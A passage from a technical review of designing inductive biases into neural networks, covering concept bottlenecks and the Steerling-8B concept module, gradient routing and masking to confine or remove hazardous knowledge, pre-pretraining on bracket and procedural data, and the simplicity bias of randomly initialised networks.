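Now train both parts at once. The encoder sees the whole photograph, including differences in the tail, and learns to give species A a score of 0.98 and species B a score of 0.92. A person reading either number would conclude that the chest is striped. The predictor, however, can calculate 100 × (c − 0.95), which is 3 for A and −3 for B. The standard conversion turns these into probabilities of 95% and 5% that the bird belongs to species A. With the usual logarithmic losses, the two solutions compare as follows:

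| Average loss per bird | Both scores are 1 | Scores are 0.98 and 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0 | 0.05 |
| Prediction loss | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The optimiser lowers the sum, so it favours the solution with leakage. This can make a correct intervention harmful. If a user sees a striped chest on a bird of species B and raises the score from 0.92 to 1, the predictor's result changes to 5 and the model becomes 99% confident that the bird belongs to species A.

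Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this leak, but it would also return the two species to 50% each, because the list of concepts is too short to separate them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common trade-off: a strict bottleneck can discard information that the task requires but the chosen concepts don't capture. Hybrid designs recover accuracy by adding a side channel of unlabelled variables that the predictor can also use. However, a network can then rely mostly on the side channel, leaving the named concepts with little influence.

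### A library of 33,732 labels

Nobody can write a complete list of concepts for general text, though six may be enough for sparrows. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to address this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that their company, Guide Labs, presented in August 2026. The results come from Guide Labs itself.

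Guide Labs began by building a library of concepts. It divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model, Mistral-Small, write tags for each passage. This produced about 14 million distinct tags. A clustering program sorted them by meaning into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" could end up in the same group. Mistral-Small rated the groups for coherence, which eliminated about 17,000, and named the rest. Guide Labs then merged near-duplicates and added short lists of labels for attributes such as tone and demographic references. The final library contains 33,732 labels.

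A smaller model learned to assign these labels, then annotated about 11 billion passages for Steerling's training. On passages the smaller model had not trained on, its labels were fairly loose. A language-model judge rated their relevance 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the original tags.

Guide Labs also checked whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but did not see the label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged 17% to be incoherent or noisy. In a second round, annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and wrong names included as a check averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the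 machine-written names suit the word lists, at least in this small sample. Neither round tested whether a variable inside Steerling encodes what its name describes.

### How Steerling uses the concepts

Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens. Like other language models, it produces a list of numbers, h, for each position it fills. It also stores a list of numbers, W_y, for each token y in its vocabulary. It multiplies h and W_y entry by entry and adds the products to get the token's logit, a raw score that is higher for more probable tokens.

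Steerling's concept module sits just before this calculation and divides h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first term, k, comes from the labelled concepts. Each concept has a fixed direction K_i and a score k_i between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The module multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results. The second term, u, is the same kind of sum over a much larger set of unlabelled concepts, which the model learns during training to represent content that the labelled concepts don't cover. The residual, ε, is what remains after subtracting k and u from h.

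Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the logit divides in the same way (the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up):

logit of y = Σ k_i (K_i · W_y) + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Take the sentence "The striker kicked the ...", with invented numbers and only three labelled concepts active:

| Source | Score | Contribution to "ball" | Contribution to "bucket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.9 |
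| Everyday objects | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |
| Idioms | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3 | 0.2 × 6.0 = 1.2 |
| Unlabelled concepts | | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Residual | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Logit** | | **7.0** | **4.0** |

A logit lead of 3 makes "ball" about 20 times as probable as "bucket", because a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Setting the football score to 0 and changing nothing else lowers the logit of "ball" to 3.4 and raises that of "bucket" to 4.9, so "bucket" becomes more probable.

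The logit of "bucket" rises because the football direction had been lowering it. Guide Labs found the same effect in its own model, where subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely. Its method for suppressing a concept therefore lowers only the logits that the concept raises.

Guide Labs trains the model with four losses. One is the ordinary loss for filling in tokens, and another compares the concept scores with the labels. A reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and an independence loss discourages the labelled and unlabelled parts from varying together. Guide Labs also removes the residual at random during training so that the model doesn't depend on it.

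The concept labels apply to whole passages, so the model can't learn from them which token expresses a concept. The concept loss only uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. For example, if two tokens have scores of 0.5 and 0.6, this probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. If a passage is labeled with the concept, the loss is small once any token has a high score, even if a reader would have picked a different token.

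Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss for filling in tokens can push extra information into the model's scores. To limit this leakage, training starts by using the correct labels in place of the scores. It uses the labels less and less often as it goes on, because the finished model will have to rely on its own scores. This substitution reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### What the exact sum establishes

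Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of explanation, if its training produces five properties:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how the output will change when someone edits a variable.
3. Validity: the edits produce states of a kind that the model encountered in training.
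4. Interpretation: the labels accurately describe what the variables encode.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

They say this is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head", and that they don't claim people can understand the entire model.

The concept module clearly has nativeness. It also has agreement for edits made within the module. In the example, the table gives the exact effect of switching off football. But Steerling's method for amplifying a concept also adds the concept's direction in earlier layers. Later layers transform that addition, so the sum no longer predicts the exact result.

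The parts would add up to h even if every concept direction were random, because the residual is defined as the remainder. Coverage, the share of the logits that comes from the concept module, is therefore more informative than an exact sum. Guide Labs reports a coverage of 87.6% for Steerling, measured by the absolute size of the contributions. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so a model could reach 100% even if its labelled concepts contributed nothing. In the example, the same formula gives "ball" a coverage of 93%, although the labelled concepts supply only 61%.

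Arithmetic can't show that the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The sum would correctly give the variable's effect, but the label would be incomplete. As evidence for the labels, they had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens its direction favours most. The average was 3.77 out of 5, which is encouraging because no loss trains this match directly. However, if those tokens were all about sport, the rating could fail to reflect the gender information, so detecting it would require a separate test for leakage.

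Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects the concepts, because the annotator assigned only about eight of the 33,732 labels to each passage. By a rough calculation, a model that ignored the text and gave every label the same low probability would have a loss of about 0.0022. The loss also falls as models grow, which is better evidence that they learn to detect the concepts.

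The decomposition also covers only the last step of the computation, after the ordinary layers of the network have produced h. The example shows that football contributed 3.6 to the logit of "ball", but not why football had a score of 0.9. The table would be the same whether the earlier layers had detected a sentence about football or had already selected the word "ball" and produced the football score as a result.

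Steerling provides two other kinds of explanation. One measures each input token's influence by comparing it with a hidden token, which is a sensible baseline because hidden tokens appear throughout the model's training. The other finds training passages that resemble the output, though Madsen and colleagues say this measures similarity rather than cause.

### What the concepts cost

The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's weights. Because the library stays the same size, this share shrinks as models grow. It was about 89% in the smallest models, which had ten million weights, and would be below 1% in the largest current ones.

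To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Guide Labs trained many smaller models over a thousandfold range of computation. Some predicted the next token, and others filled in hidden tokens as Steerling does. Guide Labs trained both kinds with and without the module, then fitted power laws to the losses, as in the studies of symmetry. Adding the module raised the scaling exponent from 0.060 to 0.070 for next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the others.

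Madsen and colleagues rightly don't claim that models with concepts improve faster with scale, although the exponents, taken literally, imply it. The library is far too big for the smallest models, so their losses start unusually high and have more room to fall. The researchers conclude that concepts worsen performance by a small amount that stays the same at every scale. Their data are compatible with this, but the small models' high losses, which make the exponents look good, also make it difficult to tell how large the penalty is for large models.

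They then used the small models to predict Steerling's loss. The prediction was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, whereas a simpler extrapolation gave 2.25. This shows that the performance of models with concepts is reasonably predictable, but not how well the same model would have done without concepts.

All four interpretability measures that Guide Labs tracked improved with more computation. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating labelled from unlabelled content, while more training data mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the tokens the concept makes more likely. A developer with a fixed computing budget can't maximise all of these at once.

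On standard benchmarks, Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Some of the gap may come from the difference in computation, so the comparison can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, but it does show that a model with a large concept module can be reasonably capable.

### Choosing where knowledge is stored

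A designer doesn't always need to label thousands of variables. To remove a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, it may be enough to know which weights hold that knowledge and delete them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to confine such knowledge to chosen weights during training.

Training calculates a gradient for each example, working backwards from the output through the layers, to find how to change each weight. During this backward pass, gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a value of 0 blocks it. The network still uses all its weights to produce the output, but the example changes only the weights that the gradient reaches.

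In the simplest experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the pictures. Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They also added a penalty for large numbers. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. A network trained only on one set of digits normally produces a code that also works for the other set, so this separation was not trivial to achieve.

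They applied the same idea to a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next token was "California", the mask allowed the training signal through only one of the numbers that the middle layers pass along. After training, that number was most strongly associated with "California", as intended, but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

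Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". A toy network shows how it could happen. Its output on a certain topic is a + b, the correct output is 1, and both weights start at 0. Labelled examples can change only b, which grows to 1. When an unlabelled example on the same topic arrives, the output is already correct, so there is no error and neither weight changes. Deleting b then removes everything the network had learned about the topic. If the unlabelled examples had come first, with no mask, a and b would each have grown to 0.5, and deleting b would have removed only half of what the network had learned.

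Absorption is routing's main advantage over filtering, in which developers leave texts they have labelled as dangerous out of the training data. A filtered model still learns from any dangerous texts they failed to label. With routing, those texts may mostly use and strengthen the block that the designer intends to delete.

The method separated concepts less cleanly in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a small block of units in the first eight layers. Deleting the block raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The block evidently held much that the model also needed for unrelated text.

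Brief further training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the hazardous texts to see whether the knowledge would come back. Afterwards the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Nearly all of that difference remained when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model hadn't merely learned to avoid certain words. But 0.18 is much smaller than 1.69, so it would be an exaggeration to say the knowledge was removed.

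### Masking the weights directly

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The designer reserves some attention heads and other units in every layer for the unwanted topic. A classifier then sorts the training texts into three groups, which the network treats differently:

| Training text | Weights that produce the output | Weights that learn |
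|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | all | reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | all except the reserved weights | all except the reserved weights |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | all | all |

At the end of training, the designer sets the reserved weights to zero. This should do less damage than in the virology experiment, because the network was already trained to work without them on texts about other subjects.

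Shilov and colleagues also apply the mask later, calculating the full gradient for every weight and then discarding the changes to the weights they want to protect. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the signal at the outputs of units, which disturbed the learning of weights further back and still let some weights outside the block learn from the unwanted texts.

The researchers tested the method on a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other units in each layer for Spanish. When the labels missed some of the Spanish stories, masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did but left the model's English somewhat worse.

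A larger test used Wikipedia, a model with 254 million weights and an imperfect classifier for biology articles. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model did worse on biology than the filtered models, even when the filter also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model needed about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text each model needed to return to the performance of a normal model:

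| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a standard method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

On this measure, deleting the block was as durable as never training the model on biology or its neighbouring subjects. This is a strong result because knowledge that developers try to remove after training often comes back quickly.

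Some knowledge still leaks into the weights that remain, because unlabelled texts can change every weight. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled texts on the unwanted topic mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. The leakage also decreased steadily as they enlarged the models from 8 million to 64 million weights. But the largest model is less than a hundredth the size of Steerling, so it's too early to assume the trend continues.

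The method guarantees only that texts the classifier labels as the unwanted topic don't change the protected weights. The Spanish experiment had an exception, because texts in both languages could change the stored representations of tokens. The protected weights can still learn about the topic from texts the classifier missed, or learn enough chemistry and medicine for the model to infer some of it.

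### Whose concepts are they?

In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) argues that developers should design concepts, as they do attention or the division of text into tokens. Researchers now mostly search for concepts in finished models, for example with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Shani notes that only some of the features found this way reappear after retraining from a different random start, which makes them a poor basis for any guarantee.

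Shani classifies the alternatives by where the concepts come from and the stage at which they enter. The concepts can come from the model's own representations or from an external source, such as a human-compiled database of facts. Changing the training objective takes relatively few resources but leaves the model's workings opaque. Changing the architecture makes concepts easy to find and edit, but it requires a more intrusive redesign. Using concepts during text generation requires fewer changes but slows the model down. Analysing a finished model requires no changes to it and provides the weakest guarantee.

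Explicit concepts also don't necessarily combine the way human concepts do, as Shani notes. Steerling, for example, adds its labelled concepts together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could both activate "dog", "man" and "biting" to the same degree, which would make the labelled part of h identical for both. The unlabelled concepts or the residual would have to encode who bit whom.

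Shani's question about whose concepts a designer imposes applies to Steerling. People judged a sample of its labels, but Mistral-Small wrote the tags and named the groups, and the choice of documents determined which subjects got the most labels. Science accounts for 38% of the library. The result is better described as one language model's classification of a particular collection of texts than as a set of human concepts, though people mostly find it understandable.

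Shani warns that fixing human concepts in a model too early may erase distinctions it would otherwise have learned from experience, while a model left to form its own concepts may divide up the world in ways that people can't follow. Steerling's unlabelled concepts are a compromise that lets the model keep distinctions missing from the library, though nobody has named those distinctions.

### Do bottlenecks help people decide?

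One of the main reasons for using named concepts is that people can check them and overrule the model when it is wrong. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 participants in two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they identified the sparrows. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80% of those each person saw. The table shows how often the participants were right:

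| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the model's concepts and its answer did better than people with no help. But seeing the answer alone gave most of the improvement, and the further gain from adding concepts was not statistically significant in either study. Concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, 68% of the judgements by people who could see its concepts were right, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. The same comparison for sparrows showed no clear benefit.

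Participants who could change the concept scores generally did so sensibly. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong scores and only 5% of the right ones. However, about a third of the participants in each study never changed anything. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which was better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

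This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who choose to use the controls may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference for the emails, so self-selection probably isn't the whole explanation. They think bottlenecks are most useful when the task is difficult for people but the concepts are easy to see, as with the markings on an unfamiliar bird. They limited the list to six concepts to avoid overloading participants, and they expect tasks with more possible answers to need longer lists and be harder on users.

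## Can a bias be taught before the main training?

A designer can give a network a soft bias by training it on carefully chosen examples before its main training. Those examples change the weights, which affects how the network generalises from later data. This method doesn't require changing the network's structure, as concept bottlenecks do, or changing which weights an example can update, as gradient routing does.

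### A preference for shape

A child who learns that an object is called a "wif" usually applies the word to other objects of the same shape, even if their colour and material differ. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In a 2002 experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues, adults taught 17-month-old children four new names in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Objects with the same name always had the same shape but differed in colour and material. By the end, the children also applied other new names to objects of the same shape, while children who had not taken part in the sessions did not.

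Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, tried the same kind of training on small networks. Each object was a list of 60 binary digits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture, and the network learned to name objects by shape. The test used an object with a new shape, colour and texture, and three candidates that each matched it in only one of these. The network's choice was the candidate whose activations were most similar to the test object's. Before training, the network chose the shape match 35% of the time, the colour match 33% and the texture match 32%. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it chose the shape match 80% of the time.

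A convolutional network trained on images reached 75% after six examples of each of eight categories. When the labels followed colour instead, the same architecture needed only three examples of each of two categories to develop a colour bias. Colour is easier to learn because a single pixel can reveal it.

The learning was slower than these numbers suggest, since the first network went through its twelve objects 200 times. A penalty on large weights was also critical when examples were scarce. When the researchers drew the textures in the ordinary colour channels, even an untrained network favoured shape, so they gave texture a separate channel. The labels determined which bias developed, but they worked together with biases that the designers had already built into the weight penalty and the input format.

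Networks that developed the shape bias faster also learned names faster, as children do. This is only a correlation, but it led Feinman and Lake to suggest that large image models might learn more efficiently if they started with shape-bias training.

### Writing a prior into the starting weights

Meta-learning is a more direct way to prepare a network. It searches for starting weights from which the network can quickly learn any task in a chosen family. The designer specifies a prior, which gives the probability of each task, and draws practice tasks from it. For a task T with loss L_T, one update from the starting weights w gives

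w′ = w − α∇L_T(w),

where ∇L_T(w) is the gradient and α is the step size. Meta-learning looks for the w that makes L_T(w′) as low as possible, averaged over the practice tasks and measured on new examples. It therefore judges the starting weights by how well the network does after the update.

A network with three weights, b, a₁ and a₂, shows why this matters. Its output is b × (a₁ × shape + a₂ × colour). In every practice task the right answer is s × shape, where s is 1 in half the tasks and −1 in the others. The network trains on one example with shape 1 and colour 1, so the right answer is s. It makes one update, using a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.5.

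| Starting weights (a₁, a₂, b) | Weights after the update | Output for shape 1, colour 0 | Output for shape 0, colour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, s) | s | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, s) | 0 | s |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Before the update, all three networks output 0 for every input, so testing their outputs would not distinguish them. After one example, the first generalises by shape, the second by colour, and the third has learned nothing. Only the first is right about both new objects, so meta-learning on these tasks would select it over the other two. Its preference for shape is still soft, because further examples in which colour matters would change a₂.

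In 2023, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to try to distil a Bayesian prior over languages into a neural network. Such a prior gives each possible language a probability before the learner sees any data. According to *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), McCoy and Griffiths meta-trained the network on procedurally generated context-free languages, whose rules allow phrases to nest inside other phrases, so that it could learn formal linguistic patterns quickly. The designer of such a system can state the intended prior exactly, but the network may not have absorbed it, because meta-training rewards only fast learning on the tasks it samples.

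### Brackets before English

Pre-pretraining is a simpler method that doesn't search for the best starting weights. A language model trains briefly on artificial data and then starts its main training on natural data from the resulting weights. Hu and colleagues used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close:

- nested: ( [ { } ] )
- crossing: ( [ { ] ) }

In a nested string, the most recently opened bracket must close first, so a model has to keep track of the order in which brackets opened to predict such strings. English has similar nested dependencies. In "The keys that the man lost are here", "man" and its verb "lost" sit between "keys" and its verb "are".

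In a crossing string, any open bracket can close next. The links in "Ann and Bob sang and danced, respectively" cross this way, since Ann sang and Bob danced. Swiss German has crossing dependencies in its ordinary syntax. To predict crossing strings, a model has to track which types of bracket are still open.

Crossing strings rank as more complex than nested ones in the Chomsky hierarchy, but they may be easier for a transformer. To check a crossing string, it can keep one count for each type of bracket, adding 1 when a bracket opens and subtracting 1 when one closes. The string is valid if no count ever falls below 0 and all the counts end at 0. These counts can't check nesting, because they would also accept ( [ ) ]. Hu and colleagues predicted that the best artificial language would be hierarchical and reliably learnable by transformers, and crossing brackets meet both conditions.

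They tested this on models with 160 million weights, which trained on about 665 million tokens of web text after different kinds of preparation:

| Preparation | Loss on web text | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| Nested brackets | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| Crossing brackets | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Copied strings, such as 123123 | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 | 71.2% |

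The grammar test BLiMP measures how often a model gives the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain".

The results for loss support the prediction, although nested brackets did almost as well as crossing ones. Random numbers and copied strings made the loss worse, so the benefit didn't come just from extra training steps. Strings that matched the bracket strings' short-range statistics but broke their rules helped less than the real ones.

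The grammar results are much weaker evidence. The largest gain was 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point spread reported for the unprepared model. Even random numbers raised the score slightly.

The amount of bracket training also mattered. Crossing brackets worked best at 500 training steps and nested brackets at about 1,000. Training on brackets beyond these points made the model worse at English.

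The best-known result comes from a model with a billion weights. When trained only on web text, it used 1.63 billion tokens. When trained first on about 0.03 billion tokens of crossing brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of web text.

Hu and colleagues then looked for traces of the bracket training in one of their prepared models. After that training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the main training, they kept only those heads active. The model predicted web text better with them than with a random half of the heads, and it did poorly with only the other half. This shows that the model kept using much the same heads, but not that the heads served the same function.

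### Different data, different skills

Brackets are one kind of procedural data, which is data that a simple algorithm generates. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers on several kinds, then fine-tuned them on test tasks. Which skills improved depended on the kind of data. Training on nested brackets helped a model find one item among many in its input. Training on a cellular automaton, a row of binary digits that a fixed rule repeatedly updates, helped a model add numbers written backwards.

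The useful weights were often in only one part of the network. The researchers trained a model to copy its input, then reused all its weights for the finding task, where it scored 18.8%. When they kept only the attention layers and reset the rest, it scored 99.0%. They also combined the attention layers from a model that had learned to remove duplicates with the other layers of a model trained on the automaton, and the combined model did well on all four tasks they tried.

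The preparation might have helped only by giving the weights a better overall size. To test this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared for finding and for addition. Some of it survived for sorting and, more importantly, for language modelling, so weight size was probably part of the explanation for those two tasks.

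The same group scaled the method up to models of 1.3 billion weights in *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiments, procedural tokens equal to only 0.1% to 0.3% of the ordinary data clearly improved the models. Models with procedural training could reach the same loss using 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual computer code or 86% of the usual mathematics problems.

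Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) thought brackets and simple algorithms were too limited, so in *Logic Before Language* they used formal proofs instead. They generated derivations from 247 rules of inference, and the model had to predict the next step, such as deriving "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". They trained a model with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of these derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

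Training on proofs first barely improved general prediction. It lowered perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, from 11.18 to 11.07, and training on brackets first lowered it by the same amount. But on 17 small tasks, including word forms and reading comprehension, the proof-trained model averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for the bracket-trained model and 77.3% for the model with neither. The proof-trained model reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than that last model.

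The comparison somewhat favours preparation, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one prepared model reached 80%. This would exclude any task that only the unprepared model learned. The main results also come from a single training run for each method, so the ten-point lead needs to be confirmed with more runs.

### What did the brackets teach?

Hu and colleagues thought that brackets give a model a bias towards the hierarchical structure of language. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), using models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, each with four mixtures of training data. Training on crossing brackets first raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. Training on ordinary text first made little difference.

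Grammar scores also rose in nine of the 12 combinations, but in only one was the average gain larger than its variation between checkpoints, which is weak evidence that the brackets taught grammar. The gains were more reliable on a test where the model has to predict the second copy of a list of nouns repeated in a passage. Scores on it rose in all 12 combinations, and in seven the gain was larger than its variation. Training first on data from a cellular automaton, which has no nesting, helped on the benchmarks about as much as training first on brackets.

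Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful bias is towards long-range retrieval, the ability to find a particular item much earlier in the text. They argue that a model has to find the matching opening bracket whenever one closes. This explanation fits their test results, but it doesn't fit crossing brackets very well, because a model can use the counting method to predict which brackets may close without locating any of them. In the small transformers that Shinnick and colleagues studied, training on nested brackets helped with finding an item, but training on crossing brackets did not. The evidence against a grammatical bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for a retrieval bias.

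The results for the task of removing duplicates are also hard to explain. It was among the most useful tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but it lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points in the models with 3 billion weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest this is because the model only has to remember which tokens have appeared, not where. The amount of training on the task may matter too, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens of it and Jiang and colleagues typically used a few million. But Cheng and colleagues used 2.5 billion tokens of a mixture containing the same task, and their model finished within a point of the unprepared one.

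Designers can control every detail of the artificial data, but these studies show that they can infer little from it about the resulting bias. They have to train the model and test it to find out what the bias is, and even then two teams can interpret the same preparation differently.

### Does the bias survive long training?

Yamaguchi and colleagues provide the best evidence that the benefits last. They extended training of the 3-billion-weight models to 100 billion tokens, and the prepared models still led by 1.6 points on one data mixture and 1.2 on another. On the second mixture, the prepared model scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the unprepared one after 84 billion. A model with 7 billion weights gained only 0.6 points on average. Nearly all these comparisons are based on single runs.

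The internal changes can last as well. After about 100 billion tokens of text, the activations of Cheng and colleagues' proof-trained model were still concentrated in fewer directions than those of the other models. Removing 40% of this model's weights reduced its accuracy on the small tasks by 14%, compared with 25% for the unprepared model.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, give reasons to doubt the practical benefit. They first reproduced an earlier result in which training first on data from a cellular automaton lowered perplexity by about 5%. They then changed the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token, which improved the model trained without the automaton data by 9.0%. With this change, models trained first on the automaton data did no better than those that weren't, so the earlier gain apparently came from compensating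 for a poor initialisation.

With the best initialisation for each method, training first on brackets or automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. A soft bias should behave this way, since it has the most influence when there is little data to override it.

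Those experiments added the artificial data to the usual training. When Stern and colleagues kept the total amount of computation fixed, the prepared models never had a lower loss than the unprepared ones. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, repeating that text worked better than using computation to train on brackets. In their longest runs, with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens, preparation improved neither the loss nor the average benchmark score.

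These results don't refute the benchmark gains in Yamaguchi and colleagues' larger models, because the two teams used different architectures and data, and preparation can affect particular skills without changing the loss much. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the initialisation, so their gains might also shrink against a better-initialised baseline. Stern and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Riazhskykh and colleagues, who reproduced the original bracket result but found it didn't hold consistently across model sizes, languages and ways of dividing text into tokens.

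Stern and colleagues also found that models' ability to predict the artificial data (brackets or automata) began to decline as soon as the main training started. But a model might forget how to predict brackets and still keep a more general bias learned from them. The researchers reply that models also got worse at computer code after their training switched to ordinary text, although code and text share much of their vocabulary. This suggests that training overwrites more than knowledge of symbols that no longer appear in the data, but it doesn't rule out that a general bias survives.

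Making the artificial data 5% of every batch prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of natural text. So a model can retain what it learned from the artificial data without getting better at language.

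## Do networks contain concepts before any training?

Most networks start training from random weights, which is the closest they come to an animal's state at birth. Even before training, they can be strongly biased toward simple rules. Some researchers also report that untrained networks contain units (single elements of a layer) that respond selectively to faces or to particular numbers of dots.

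### Random weights favour simple rules

Suppose a single unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above zero. Its weights are random, and each is as likely to be negative as positive. If all seven are negative, the unit outputs 0 for all 128 combinations of inputs, and the chance of this is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. A rule assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, about 3 × 10³⁸. Random weights therefore make the rule "always 0" more than 10³⁶ times as likely as it would be if all rules were equally likely. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a more general result, that a unit of this kind is biased towards rules that give nearly all inputs the same answer, and therefore towards simple rules.

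A single unit can't express most rules, so larger networks provide a better test. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They gave it random weights, recorded its answers to all 128 input combinations as a string of 128 digits, and repeated this many times with new weights. They measured each string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the string mostly repeats earlier patterns. All the rules that came up often had low complexity.

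The proposed bound on the probability P of a rule f is

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the rule's complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on the rule. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the highest probability a rule can have. The formula gives only a ceiling, so a rule can be simple and still be rare. For example, the single unit above can never compute "exactly one of the first two inputs is 1". Each of those inputs would need a positive weight to produce a 1 by itself, and then the two together would also produce a 1.

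These experiments didn't show that the bias makes trained networks generalise well, because researchers had no good way to weaken it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it by drawing the networks' weights from a wider bell curve. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Their networks had ten layers and used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. They varied the curve's width from 1 to 8, and the preference for simple rules weakened as the width increased.

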